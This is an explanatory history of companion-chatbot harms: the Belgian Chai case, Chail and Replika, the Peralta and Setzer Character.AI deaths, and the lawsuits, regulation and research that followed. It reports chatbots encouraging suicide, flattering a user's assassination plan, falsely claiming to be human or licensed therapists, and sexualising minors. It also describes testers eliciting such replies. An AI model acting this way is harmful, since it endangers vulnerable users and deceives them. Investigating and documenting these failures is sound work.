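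### The warning message and the tests

De Standaard tested the app before the company changed anything. Its reporter created a chatbot called Shirley and posed as a depressed person. Shirley tried to cheer the reporter up a few times, and a little later encouraged suicide. The app never showed a warning or a helpline number, although most social networks do. It did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off, and it kept urging the reporter to pay €14 a month to send more than the 70 free messages a day. Chai had built nothing that responded to a user who talked about dying, although Replika already had prewritten replies for such messages.

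The newspaper sent Rialan a screenshot late in the week before La Libre's article. He answered that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. Some days later he sent back a screenshot that was supposed to show that since Monday, the day before the story broke, users who mentioned suicide had been getting a notice telling them to contact a support organisation.

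William Beauchamp, the other founder, described the feature in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) as helpful text underneath the conversation, like that on Twitter and Instagram. He said the team had worked on it around the clock since hearing of the death. In his example, a user asked a chatbot named Emiko what it thought of suicide and got a mildly disapproving remark and a hotline. But when Vice's reporters tried the app, it still produced dangerous information about suicide. The article is inconsistent about how much prompting this took. Its opening says the app needed "very little prompting", but a later passage says the reporters explicitly asked for help to die.

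These were a few conversations by journalists looking for a failure, so we can't infer from them how often the app failed with real users. They do show that what happened to Pierre did not depend on a peculiarity of his chatbot or his way of writing. De Standaard's reporter quickly got a similar result with a new character that had a different name.

The fix also addressed only part of the problem. A notice below the chat gives the user a phone number but does not change the chatbot's reply, and it appears only if the software detects the subject. Pierre's last messages were explicitly about dying and would presumably have triggered it. A remark about sacrifice, or about living together in paradise, would have been much less likely to do so.

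### Who saw more than one case

Several people connected the death to something larger almost at once, though they did not agree on what that was.

Reporters came closest to the later idea of a companion-chatbot problem. Vice's article on Pierre also covered the unwanted sexual messages and the later crises among Replika's users. De Standaard drew the same comparison and added that in 2021 a Replika chatbot had told an Italian journalist to kill someone, and another journalist had got one to advise suicide. Verheyden, although sceptical about Pierre's case, mentioned it together with a Washington Post story about a person whose chatbot stopped returning their love after an update. All of this appeared within about a week, so the similarity between the first two episodes was in print by early April 2023, though nobody had yet shown a common cause.

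Pierre Dewitte, a law researcher at KU Leuven, came close to naming one. He told the newspaper Le Soir, in remarks that Vice translated, that the case showed "an extremely strong emotional dependence" that had led the man to suicide. The evidence did not establish that the dependence led to his suicide, but Dewitte's description of the dependence matched what Claire had seen.

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the family the week before the article came out. He called the death "a serious precedent" and said that the first task was to establish who was responsible for such an event. He also said that companies must not use technology to escape their responsibilities. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reported that he meant to act against the misuse of artificial intelligence. His one concrete step was a working group to propose changes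 to the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. Michel spoke about algorithms, ChatGPT and deepfakes, but not about companion apps in particular.

### The open letter on manipulation

On 30 March, La Libre printed an open letter by five academics, with 50 co-signatories from fields including law, medicine, engineering and philosophy. Smuha, De Ketelaere, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2023) argued that the danger was emotional manipulation and that the draft AI Act would do little about it. The draft did not list chatbots as high-risk, and their providers would only have to tell users that they were talking to a machine. It forbade only manipulation that caused physical or mental harm, which the academics called far from easy to prove.

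Pierre's case illustrates both points. He had told his wife that he knew Eliza was a chatbot, so he would have learned nothing from a notice disclosing it. His family had kept the complete logs, more evidence than most families would have, but no one could show that the conversations caused his death.

The letter called for a public awareness campaign, research into how AI affects fundamental rights, and developers to look for risks before releasing products. It also called for every measure needed to prevent a recurrence, and for people to treat the case as an alarm. In product-safety terms, it presented a single death as a signal. There was little choice, since according to the letter the new law was expected to take effect in 2025 at the earliest, which would be too late.

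De Ketelaere had brokered the interview, commented on it as an expert and co-written the letter that responded to it. The article, the expert opinion and the call for action were therefore not three independent assessments of the case, though there was nothing improper in this. The letter also competed for attention with a more famous one. *Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité* (Lovens, 2023) described a "mad week" in which Elon Musk and hundreds of experts called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

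### Marcus's prediction

In August 2022, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of large language models, wrote a forecast for WIRED, which published it that December. He later summarised it in *A few dark words about chatbots and death* as a prediction that 2023 would bring the first death linked to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide.

The forecast came true within three months. Chai alone claimed 5 million users at the time, and sooner or later one who died by suicide was bound to leave behind a long and disturbing conversation, so the forecast's success proves less than it seems to. But it does show that an outsider could foresee this kind of incident just from knowing how such models behave.

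In April 2023 Marcus answered questions about the case in his newsletter, more cautiously than many headlines had treated it. He called causality "murky" and wrote that Pierre had clearly been vulnerable already and that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible. But he expected more such incidents, perhaps hundreds or thousands, because companies were releasing chatbots so fast and with almost no regulation. He also pointed to the scale of use and the intimacy people develop with chatbots. In May he cited the case to a US Senate subcommittee as an example of what language models could do.

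Marcus and the Belgian academics drew different general lessons from Pierre's death. Smuha and her co-authors saw the problem as a system that influenced people's emotions. Marcus thought the chatbot's last messages were simply incompetent and that no trained therapist would have sent them. He expected language models to give a lot of bad advice, on physical as well as mental health, because they are unreliable and have no real grasp of psychology. If he was right, the danger extended to every chatbot, and a better model would reduce it. If Smuha and her co-authors were right, the danger was greatest in products built to form a bond with users, and a more capable model might increase it. Marcus also ranked the problem below misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs.

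One of his readers raised an objection that neither view had addressed. Critics in the eighteenth century had blamed Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* for a wave of suicides, and the reader asked what this chatbot had done that a novel could not. The most likely answer is that the chatbot could respond to a particular man's fears about the climate at any hour and tell him that he loved it more than his wife, while a novel is the same for every reader. This argument is based on how the product works, though, and no one in 2023 had data showing that it made chatbots more dangerous than books.

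Other readers, commenting on a translation of De Standaard's article, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, blamed one careless company for the death.

### No known inquiry

The most specific demand for an investigation came on 3 June 2023, when the *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) asked Belgium's economy minister to consider measures against the app and the ministry's inspectors to open an inquiry. It relied on existing Belgian law rather than the AI Act. That law required any product to be reasonably safe in foreseeable use, and the complaint argued that Chai's app was not, for several reasons. The app stores rated it for ages 17 and over, but nothing stopped a child from using it. Neither the website nor the terms of service adequately warned that a chatbot might produce false, sexual or violent messages. The company advertised the chatbots as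 friends, which exposed users to "emotional dependence but also emotional manipulation". The complaint also expressed strong doubts that the company had assessed the risks before release.

This approach avoided the difficulty raised in the open letter, because a product can be unsafe whether or not anyone can prove that it killed a particular person. The complaint drew on reports from several users as well as on Pierre's death, though it stated as fact that the chatbot had contributed to that death, which nobody had established. It treated companion chatbots as a consumer product with a foreseeable hazard, two years before officials commonly saw them that way.

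No investigation by the ministry or prosecutors has come to light since, and European law did not change in the way the academics had wanted. The AI Act does not class companion apps such as Chai and Character.AI as high-risk, and the legal scholar Henry Fraser has noted that their providers essentially need only tell users they are dealing with an AI system. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* called on the EU to revive its abandoned AI liability directive, at least for chatbots. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, was still asking for the Act to recognise the psychological damage of dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring proof of physical harm.

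## Further cases occur, mostly out of public view, April 2023 to September 2024

Jaswant Singh Chail, a Replika user in England, had already spent fifteen months in secure hospitals when La Libre reported the Belgian man's death in March 2023. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he had got into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. Doctors who assessed him after his arrest noted that he believed he was in a romantic relationship with "a female from an app". Few people outside the hospitals and the prosecution can have known about the app until the case came to court in 2023.

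### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives a detailed account of the case. The judge had Chail's journal, extracts from his chats, and evidence three psychiatrists gave over six days.

Chail formed his plan before he joined Replika. He told one of the psychiatrists that he conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops fired on a crowd of Indians. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, then joined Replika on 2 December and created a companion called Sarai.

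Within three days he had told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 11 December he wrote that he would probably die achieving his purpose, and Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it answered that it didn't think so. The New Daily (2023), in its report on the sentencing, quoted other replies that flattered him: "That's very wise" and "I know that you are very well trained". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and Sarai reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. Sarai said it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

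These replies contradict each other, as one would expect from a model that continues whatever story the user brings. The most likely reply from a loving companion was to beg Chail to live when he wrote about dying and to admire him when he wrote about his mission. The judge quoted only extracts from long conversations, so we can't tell which kind of reply was more common.

Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. By then he had reasons to present himself well, but Hilliard accepted the explanation. The chatbot may have helped to stop the attack as well as encouraging it, which makes the case harder to classify than it appeared in the headlines.

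The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's state of mind. Christian Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic. Brown said that Chail, who was lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given him. Nigel Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, saw no psychosis, partly because Chail had tried to apologise for what he was doing, as the BBC (2023) reported. Blackwood thought Chail had always been able to recognise that he was talking to an AI, but that its supportive replies "may have served to bolster and reinforce" his intentions. Dr Hafferty believed that Chail had lost contact with reality and had formed an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot that he later described as real.

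Two experts who disagreed about the diagnosis both thought the chatbot might have strengthened his resolve. This is better evidence than anything public about the Belgian man, because these doctors had examined the patient and had to defend their opinions in court. But the evidence concerns only the last three weeks of a plan he had held for most of a year.

Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas and was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But the judge also found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that he was still significantly responsible. On 5 October 2023 the judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in Broadmoor, with a further five years on licence. The court had to decide how guilty Chail was, and Hilliard made no finding about whether Replika was safe. Reporters mentioned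 the app. Fortune (2023) wrote that Chail had shared his mission only with an AI-powered "girlfriend", but its report, like the hearing, was about his crime and his sanity.

From then on, anyone could compare the two men. Both had been in serious difficulty before they opened an app, and both told a companion that they expected to die and received replies about being together afterwards. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big part of his motivation. Different companies made the apps, so one firm's carelessness could not explain both cases. But the Belgian man had threatened nobody else, and the public never learned whether he had been psychotic.

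### A 13-year-old in Colorado

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, five weeks after Chail's sentence. She had been using Character.AI. Her death became widely known only on 16 September 2025, when her parents sued the company, its founders and Google. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents the family, filed two other suits the same day on behalf of children who had survived.

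No court has tested the parents' allegations. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to settle the Colorado suits along with those in Florida, New York and Texas.

The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reported that, according to the lawsuit, Juliana was an honour-roll student who had begun to feel isolated when she started confiding in a chatbot called Hero. She talked to it every day for about three months. Her parents later recovered 300 pages of transcripts, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209*. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) quoted the chatbot's reply when she wrote about her fears over her friendships: "I'm here to lend an ear whenever you need it". Her parents allege that she told it several times that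 she planned to kill herself, and that it never offered help or pointed her to any.

They also allege that other characters on the app drew her into sexual conversations. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS News that 10 to 20 chatbots had done this and that Juliana had not started any of the exchanges. Her account is a grieving parent's reading of the transcripts, but it resembles complaints adult Replika users made in January 2023.

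Italy had already put the danger to children on record in its order against Replika when Juliana opened the app, but that order applied to one company in one country. According to CBS News's summary of the Colorado lawsuit, Character.AI's app-store ratings presented it as safe for children aged 12 and up. Those ratings have since risen to "Teen" in Google's store and 17+ in Apple's.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Character.AI announced a suicide helpline pop-up only after the first American lawsuit in October 2024. Chai had added a similar notice in March 2023. A notice might not have helped Juliana, but it was a simple precaution, and Character.AI went without it for a year and a half after its competitor had publicly adopted it.

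### How long each case took to become public

The table compares these two cases with the deaths of the Belgian man and Sewell Setzer III, the Florida teenager whose mother brought the first American lawsuit. The lag is the time between the harm and the first wide report that a chatbot was involved, which can come much later than the first report of the event.

| Case | Date of harm | First wide report of the chatbot's role | Lag |
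|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail (Replika) | 25 December 2021 | 5 October 2023 at the latest | At most 649 days |
| Belgian man (Chai) | Not published | 28 March 2023 | Unknown, at least some weeks |
| Juliana Peralta (Character.AI) | 8 November 2023 | 16 September 2025 | 678 days |
| Sewell Setzer III (Character.AI) | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 days |

Chail's figure is an upper limit because the psychiatrists gave evidence before the day he was sentenced, and those hearings probably led to some of the reports about the chatbot. For the Belgian man, we know only that two Flemish newsrooms had heard of the case weeks before La Libre published it.

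The public learned of the chatbot link in these four cases from a criminal prosecution, an email by a dead man's father-in-law, and two lawsuits, not from a company or a health authority. The long delays in the American cases are partly due to the time a family needs to find the conversations, look for a lawyer and prepare a complaint. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* credits The Washington Post with the original report on Juliana, but that report was also about the lawsuit.

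By the end of 2023, three of these cases had happened and two were public. By the middle of 2024, all four had happened, but still only two were public. The Florida suit made a third public by the end of 2024, and the fourth became public in September 2025. Each of these counts rises by one if it includes the distress of Replika's users in February 2023, which was public from the start.

A Texas family sued Character.AI in federal court on 9 December 2024, represented by the same lawyers who had brought the Florida case. The mother, A.F., later told a Senate subcommittee that she had been the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). She alleged harm to her son's physical and mental health. Harm of that kind has no single date, so the case doesn't fit in the table, but it was public by the end of 2024 and including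 it would make the total four of five.

All of these numbers are minimums, because they leave out any user whose family kept the chats private or never found them. They also rely on a list of cases that people now think belong together, which nobody had in mid-2024.

The two cases the public did not know about in mid-2024 were also the two most alike. A 13-year-old and a 14-year-old, both Character.AI users, died 112 days apart. The cases the public did know about involved a Belgian father in his thirties and an English would-be assassin, who had used different products and done very different things. Character.AI kept both teenagers' conversations on its servers, but a company can't tell from an inactive account that its user has died.

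Juliana also repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in her journal, and according to The Star, Setzer had written the same words in his. The Colorado lawsuit cites this as a sign that she expected to join the character in its reality by dying. An investigator who had both journals in late 2024 would surely have wanted to know where the phrase came from. It may not have come from the app, though. "Shifting", or moving one's mind into a fictional world, was already a pastime among teenagers online. The chatbots could have reinforced an idea that both children had picked up elsewhere.

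### A forecast of delusions

In August 2023, before most of these cases were known, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark wrote a two-page editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He asked whether chatbots would produce delusions in people prone to psychosis.

According to *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025), Østergaard thought that the contradiction between feeling that one is talking to a person and knowing that it is a machine might fuel delusions in people already inclined to them. The chatbot might then make things worse by confirming the user's far-fetched ideas. In his invented examples, one user believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a climate plan to save the planet.

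The second example closely resembles the case of the Belgian man, reported five months earlier, although he had reportedly offered his own life rather than a plan. Østergaard had no verified clinical case, and in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) he described his 2023 concern as "merely based on speculation". That was enough reason for doctors to learn to ask patients about chatbots, as he recommended, but regulators would have had little to act on.

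A fairly good example appeared only two months later, in Hilliard's sentencing remarks. The court found that Chail had been psychotic and had believed an angel was speaking to him through a companion app, and it had seen both his chats and his medical history. The case wasn't a clean test of the hypothesis, because Chail said he had experienced such figures since childhood, and the judge thought his psychosis might have begun as early as September 2021, well before he joined Replika. The chatbot had apparently become part of an existing delusion, which still fits the weaker half of Østergaard's question, whether chatbots can maintain delusions they did not start.

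Few people seem to have read the editorial at first. Dolan reports that it was getting roughly 100 views a month in May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June, when newspapers were running many stories about ChatGPT and delusions. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that users, and especially their relatives, had meanwhile been writing privately to Østergaard about similar experiences.

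Clinical reports took even longer to appear. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes its case as among the first from clinical practice. The patient, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis, came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her psychiatrists had both her medical history and her chat logs, the combination that VRT's reporters had asked about in vain in Belgium. The cause was still uncertain. She had slept very little and was taking prescription stimulants, and when she relapsed three months later, her delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot. But the logs from before her first admission convinced the psychiatrists that the chatbot had helped form her delusions.

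Østergaard's group later searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Healthcare in Europe. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 of them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the search could find only patients whose doctors had written a word such as "chatbot" in the notes, and a doctor who had never heard of the problem had little reason to do that.

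### Mozilla examines the apps' privacy

In February 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romance chatbots, including Replika and Chai, and put a privacy warning on every one. The review mainly covered what the companies did with users' intimate messages and how well they protected them.

These problems were real and affected every user, including the great majority who never came to harm. But a company could have earned full marks in such a review while its chatbot played along with a suicidal user. The Italian authority had also examined Replika through data protection a year earlier. Both the review and the authority could draw on established questions about data protection, but in early 2024 there were no equally established questions about emotional dependence.

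### Studies that found benefits

Much of the research on Replika had been about why people used it and whether it helped them. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, published in 2022, found that 14 of 59 users had turned to the app to combat loneliness, and another five for help with problems such as anxiety and depression. One 57-year-old woman wrote that she "needed help with panic attacks". Users like these stood to benefit most if the app worked well, but presumably they would also be harmed most if it didn't.

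In January 2024, two months after Juliana Peralta's death and a month before Setzer's, Maples, Cerit and colleagues published *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. All were adults, and about three quarters lived in the United States. The researchers, at Stanford University, emailed people from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card for a questionnaire that took 40 to 60 minutes. It included standard scales for loneliness and social support, and 13 open questions about the participants' lives and their use of the app, whose written answers the researchers sorted by theme.

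Thirty participants, or 3%, said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that on at least one occasion the app had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Half of participants described it as a friend or companion, 18% reported something like therapy, and 24% reported positive changes in their lives. These groups overlapped, and 37% reported no benefit. About three times as many participants said the app had encouraged contact with other people as said it had replaced such contact, though most mentioned neither.

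Nine in ten participants also counted as lonely on the scale, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. Among the thirty who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt, 23% mentioned feeling depressed, compared with 6% of the rest.

Thirty people volunteering the same extraordinary claim is hard to dismiss, and some of them may well have been right, but the study's design can't show how many were. The survey compared them only with other Replika users, not with equally desperate people who had no chatbot. Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it, and those who come through a crisis will naturally credit whatever they were relying on at the time. The paper is also inconsistent about what it found. Its abstract reports that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", meaning their thoughts of suicide, while the results section reports that it stopped them from attempting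 suicide, which can happen even if the thoughts continue.

A more basic limit is that the survey could include people who believed the app had saved them, but no one who had died. By requiring more than a month of use, it also left out people who had quickly given up on the app. Maples and colleagues did record a few complaints. One participant felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, and two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations. The researchers saw no clear pattern of harm, but their sample was poorly suited to detecting one.

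Replika had also changed since the students answered in late 2021, when it relied more on scripted dialogue. According to the paper, clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley had written some of the scripts, and the app immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Chai had no such safeguard when De Standaard tested it in March 2023. Even if Replika did save lives in 2021, that would not show that a different company's product did the same two years later.

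Chail joined Replika in the same season as the survey, so his chats offer a rough check on the paper's description of the app. Maples and colleagues write that Replika "was not programmed to initiate therapeutic or intimate relationships" at the time. Yet on 9 December 2021, a week after Chail signed up, Sarai asked him how he felt about role play and suggested that it might be romantic. The company may not have deliberately programmed this, but the language model still did it. Replika gave both lonely students and a lonely would-be assassin a companion that was always available and on their side, so one product could have good and bad outcomes in the same season.

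Maples and colleagues warned that others should study their result further before drawing conclusions, because of selection bias and possible evidence to the contrary. In an *Author Correction* the following month, they added that a Stanford seed grant had paid for the work.

The paper also cites La Libre's article on the Belgian death twice, once for a case in which a chatbot "might actually contribute to suicidal ideation" and once for accusations that such chatbots promote it. The death had entered the research literature within ten months, as a possible exception in a paper about the chatbots' benefits. The paper does not mention Chail, although three months earlier the court had published his conversations with the app that the paper studied.

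## A mother sues Character.AI over her son's death, October 2024 to January 2026

Megan Garcia, a lawyer who lives in Orlando, Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after using the app for ten months. Google had rehired both founders in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to Character.AI's models. Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups that represented Garcia, describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The parties settled before trial, so her account of Sewell's last months remains a set of allegations.

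### April 2023 to February 2024

Her lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, set out that account in their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). Sewell joined Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday and 17 days after La Libre reported the Belgian man's death. By May or June he had become withdrawn, and he quit his school basketball team. He couldn't wake up in the morning, and the school cited him six times for lateness. It also disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began paying for a $9.99 monthly subscription with a card he normally used for snacks.

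He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. The lawyers allege that characters had sexual conversations with him even though he had mentioned his age in his chats. In his journal, he included his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. In an undated entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a single day without the character and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

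His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and recommended less time on social media.

On 23 February 2024 Sewell got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote that day that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about Dany. He tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle and work computer. On 28 February he found the phone and told the character that he was coming home. Its reply encouraged him, and he died soon afterwards.

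If this account is right, Sewell was emotionally dependent in the way Replika's users had described a year earlier. But his parents, not a company's update, cut off his access, and he died after getting it back.

The chatbot's messages about suicide were inconsistent, as Sarai's were in Chail's case. The lawyers allege that the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject once Sewell had raised it. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced a doubt, it told him that this was no reason to hold back. In another exchange, which the judge later quoted, Sewell promised to keep living and asked the character not to hurt itself "either", which suggests that it had just asked the same of him. The last exchange was about coming home, which a language model playing out a love story could easily continue as a reunion.

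The lawyers themselves disclosed a weakness in the transcripts. Character.AI let users rewrite a chatbot's reply, and the app then marked the message as "edited". Some messages in Sewell's chats had that mark, and his mother could not see the original wording. The lawyers believed the company had the originals, or should have had them.

The cause of his decline is also unclear. The decline began within weeks of his first use of the app, as one would expect if the app was harming him, but a boy who was becoming depressed for other reasons might also have withdrawn into a chatbot. The lawyers cited the therapist's view that some sort of addiction was behind the decline, but the therapist was thinking of social media, so that view is limited evidence about the app's role.

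### "Unknown to everyone but Defendants"

The lawyers wrote that the app's dangerous qualities were "unknown to everyone but Defendants". Nowhere in the complaint's 93 pages did they mention the Belgian man, Chai or Replika. They cited other evidence that the danger was foreseeable:

- a 2023 letter in which 54 attorneys general warned about AI and the exploitation of children;
- *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen;
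- the ELIZA effect;
- a Google research paper, with Shazeer and De Freitas among its authors, which noted that people extend social expectations to chatbots even when they know they are not human;
- reports that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot because of concerns about safety and fairness;
- app-store reviews from users whose characters had turned sexual unprompted, much like the complaints about Replika in January 2023.

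They also noted that some competitors at least claimed to admit only adults. Replika fits that description, but they named no one.

This list weakens the claim that only the defendants knew. The general danger was public, and so was one death, the Belgian case, which Gary Marcus had mentioned to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. But the claim was legally useful, because Garcia argued that the company should have warned her, and under Florida law a person who already knew of a risk can't blame the lack of a warning. Citing the Belgian case would have helped her show that the company should have foreseen a suicide, but it would also have made the danger look less secret. Her lawyers may have left it out for that reason, or because they didn't know of it or thought that an adult on another app had little to do with a 14-year-old. A reader of the complaint would have thought Sewell's death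 was unprecedented.

The lawyers also insisted that Character.AI was not social media. Section 230, an American law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, and users had created most of the app's characters. Garcia therefore needed to show that the company, through its model, had written what the characters told her son. The distinction also separated her case from the many suits against social media companies that the courts were already handling together.

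It was a fair description of the product, since no other person took part in Sewell's conversations. But the lawyers based part of their argument about adolescent brains on warnings about social media. One paragraph refers to advertisers who benefit from the app, though another states that the company doesn't seem to be trying to make money from advertising.

### The tests and the alleged defects

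In June 2024, the lawyers had a tester pose as a 13-year-old and create three characters, each with a rule, to show who controlled them. Beth Dutton, from the television series *Yellowstone*, was told never to kiss anyone but did so after a few exchanges. A second character was told never to tell a story but told one when asked. A third, Clean Talker, was told never to swear but supplied a list of swear words. When the tester asked again in a new chat, Clean Talker gave some after a little hesitation.

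A persona is only text in the model's context, so training can outweigh it. The tests support the claim that a character's creator does not fully control it, but they don't show that the company wanted any particular reply.

In August 2024 another tester registered as a child who had turned 13 that day and talked to characters the app recommended. One, called Mental Health Helper, replied that it was a real person. Another produced 4,135 words of mostly sexual roleplay in response to 80 words from the supposed child. The company's filter blocked a reply eight times, but the conversation went on in the same way.

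In the June test, a character first said that joining it was too dangerous. When the tester, posing as a child, wrote of not wanting to be here anymore, the character invited the child to come to its reality. Two other companies' chatbots had made similar promises of being together to the Belgian man and to Chail.

The tests lasted about two hours in all, and the lawyers were looking for failures, so we can't tell how often teenagers received such replies. But the testers had told the app that they were children, so a lack of information about their age doesn't excuse the replies.

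From this and Sewell's chats, the lawyers drew up a list of design defects:

- Characters imitated people. They wrote "uhm", displayed three dots as if typing, could speak in a realistic voice and often insisted that they were human.
- Nothing kept children out, and until about July 2024 the app's rating in Apple's store was 12 and over.
- Characters had sexual conversations with users who had identified themselves as minors.
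- Some characters posed as therapists. One that Sewell had talked to called itself licensed and had at least 27.4 million chats to its name.
- When a user wrote about suicide, the app offered no effective help and sometimes kept the subject going.

The lawyers proposed several safer designs, including restricting the app to adults, requiring a paid subscription as a check on age, adding parental controls and removing the chatbot's human mannerisms. They argued that these mannerisms add little to a chatbot's usefulness and mainly serve to keep people on the app. That may be true of an assistant, but people use companion apps for company, which a chatbot that never wrote "I" could hardly provide. The proposal to remove the mannerisms also had the widest consequences, because if a court had found them defective, nearly every companion app would have had the same defect. The lawyers presented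 the death as unprecedented, but the hazard they described was common to companion apps.

They also had a theory of why the company built the app this way. By their estimate it cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers. To break even, each would have had to pay

$$\frac{\$30{,}000{,}000}{139{,}000} \approx \$216 \text{ a month}$$

when the actual price was $9.99. The lawyers concluded that the real value lay in users' intimate conversations, which the company used to train its models. That's possible, but start-ups often run at a loss while they look for customers, so the gap alone doesn't prove it.

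### The legal theories

The complaint had eleven counts. Most of them rested on five ideas.

| Legal theory | What Garcia would have had to prove | What she alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm, whether or not the company was careless | The app imitated people and exposed minors to sexual content, although safer designs were feasible |
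| Strict liability for failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning, and this led to the harm | With a warning, she would have kept Sewell off the app |
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take reasonable care, did not take it, and so caused the harm | It knew or should have known that the app would hurt minors |
| Negligence per se | The company broke a law that protects people like the victim, and so caused the harm | The sexual conversations violated Florida's law against the exploitation of children online |
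| Deceptive and unfair practices | The company misled customers, who suffered a loss as a result | Characters claimed to be real people or licensed therapists |

The remaining counts included intentionally causing emotional distress and profiting unjustly from Sewell's data. Garcia asked for money, warnings to parents, filters for harmful content, and the deletion of models the company had trained on data improperly obtained from minors.

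Strict liability was attractive because it did not require the mother to prove carelessness, but it applies only to products, and lawyers had long disputed whether an app is one. All five theories also required proof that the company's conduct had caused the harm, which the June 2023 complaint to the Belgian ministry had not needed.

### The defence

Character.AI announced safety features and suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Vice wrote that the timing seemed to "lack sincerity". The company had presumably begun work on the features earlier, since it could hardly have built them in a day. According to Garcia's lawyers, it had also raised the app's age rating and changed its content settings around July 2024. It later barred minors from open-ended chat.

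In January 2025 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on free speech grounds. Courthouse News quoted its claim that "the medium makes no difference". AEI, a Washington think tank, quoted the company's argument that courts had consistently thrown out negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and that the order Garcia wanted would violate that right.

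The argument had support in earlier cases, in which American courts had rejected suits that blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* and violent video games for deaths. It also restated in legal terms a question that one of Marcus's readers had asked in 2023, about what a chatbot had done that a novel could not. Garcia replied that Character.AI's output was not speech in the legal sense.

Google denied responsibility, saying it had neither made nor distributed the app. It described itself as an investor and a supplier of services. Garcia's lawyers alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that the founders had left to get around Google's safety rules.

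*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) includes a sworn declaration from Shazeer that contradicts this. Shazeer stated that the company had built a new model without Google's proprietary code or data, and had bought most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. His lawyers added that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure. Shazeer had an obvious interest in making this case, and no jury heard either side's account.

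### A second family sues in Texas

A.F.'s family sued in Texas in December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* described the suit as similar to Garcia's. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the Texas case, and the judge had not ruled when the law firm wrote in mid-2025.

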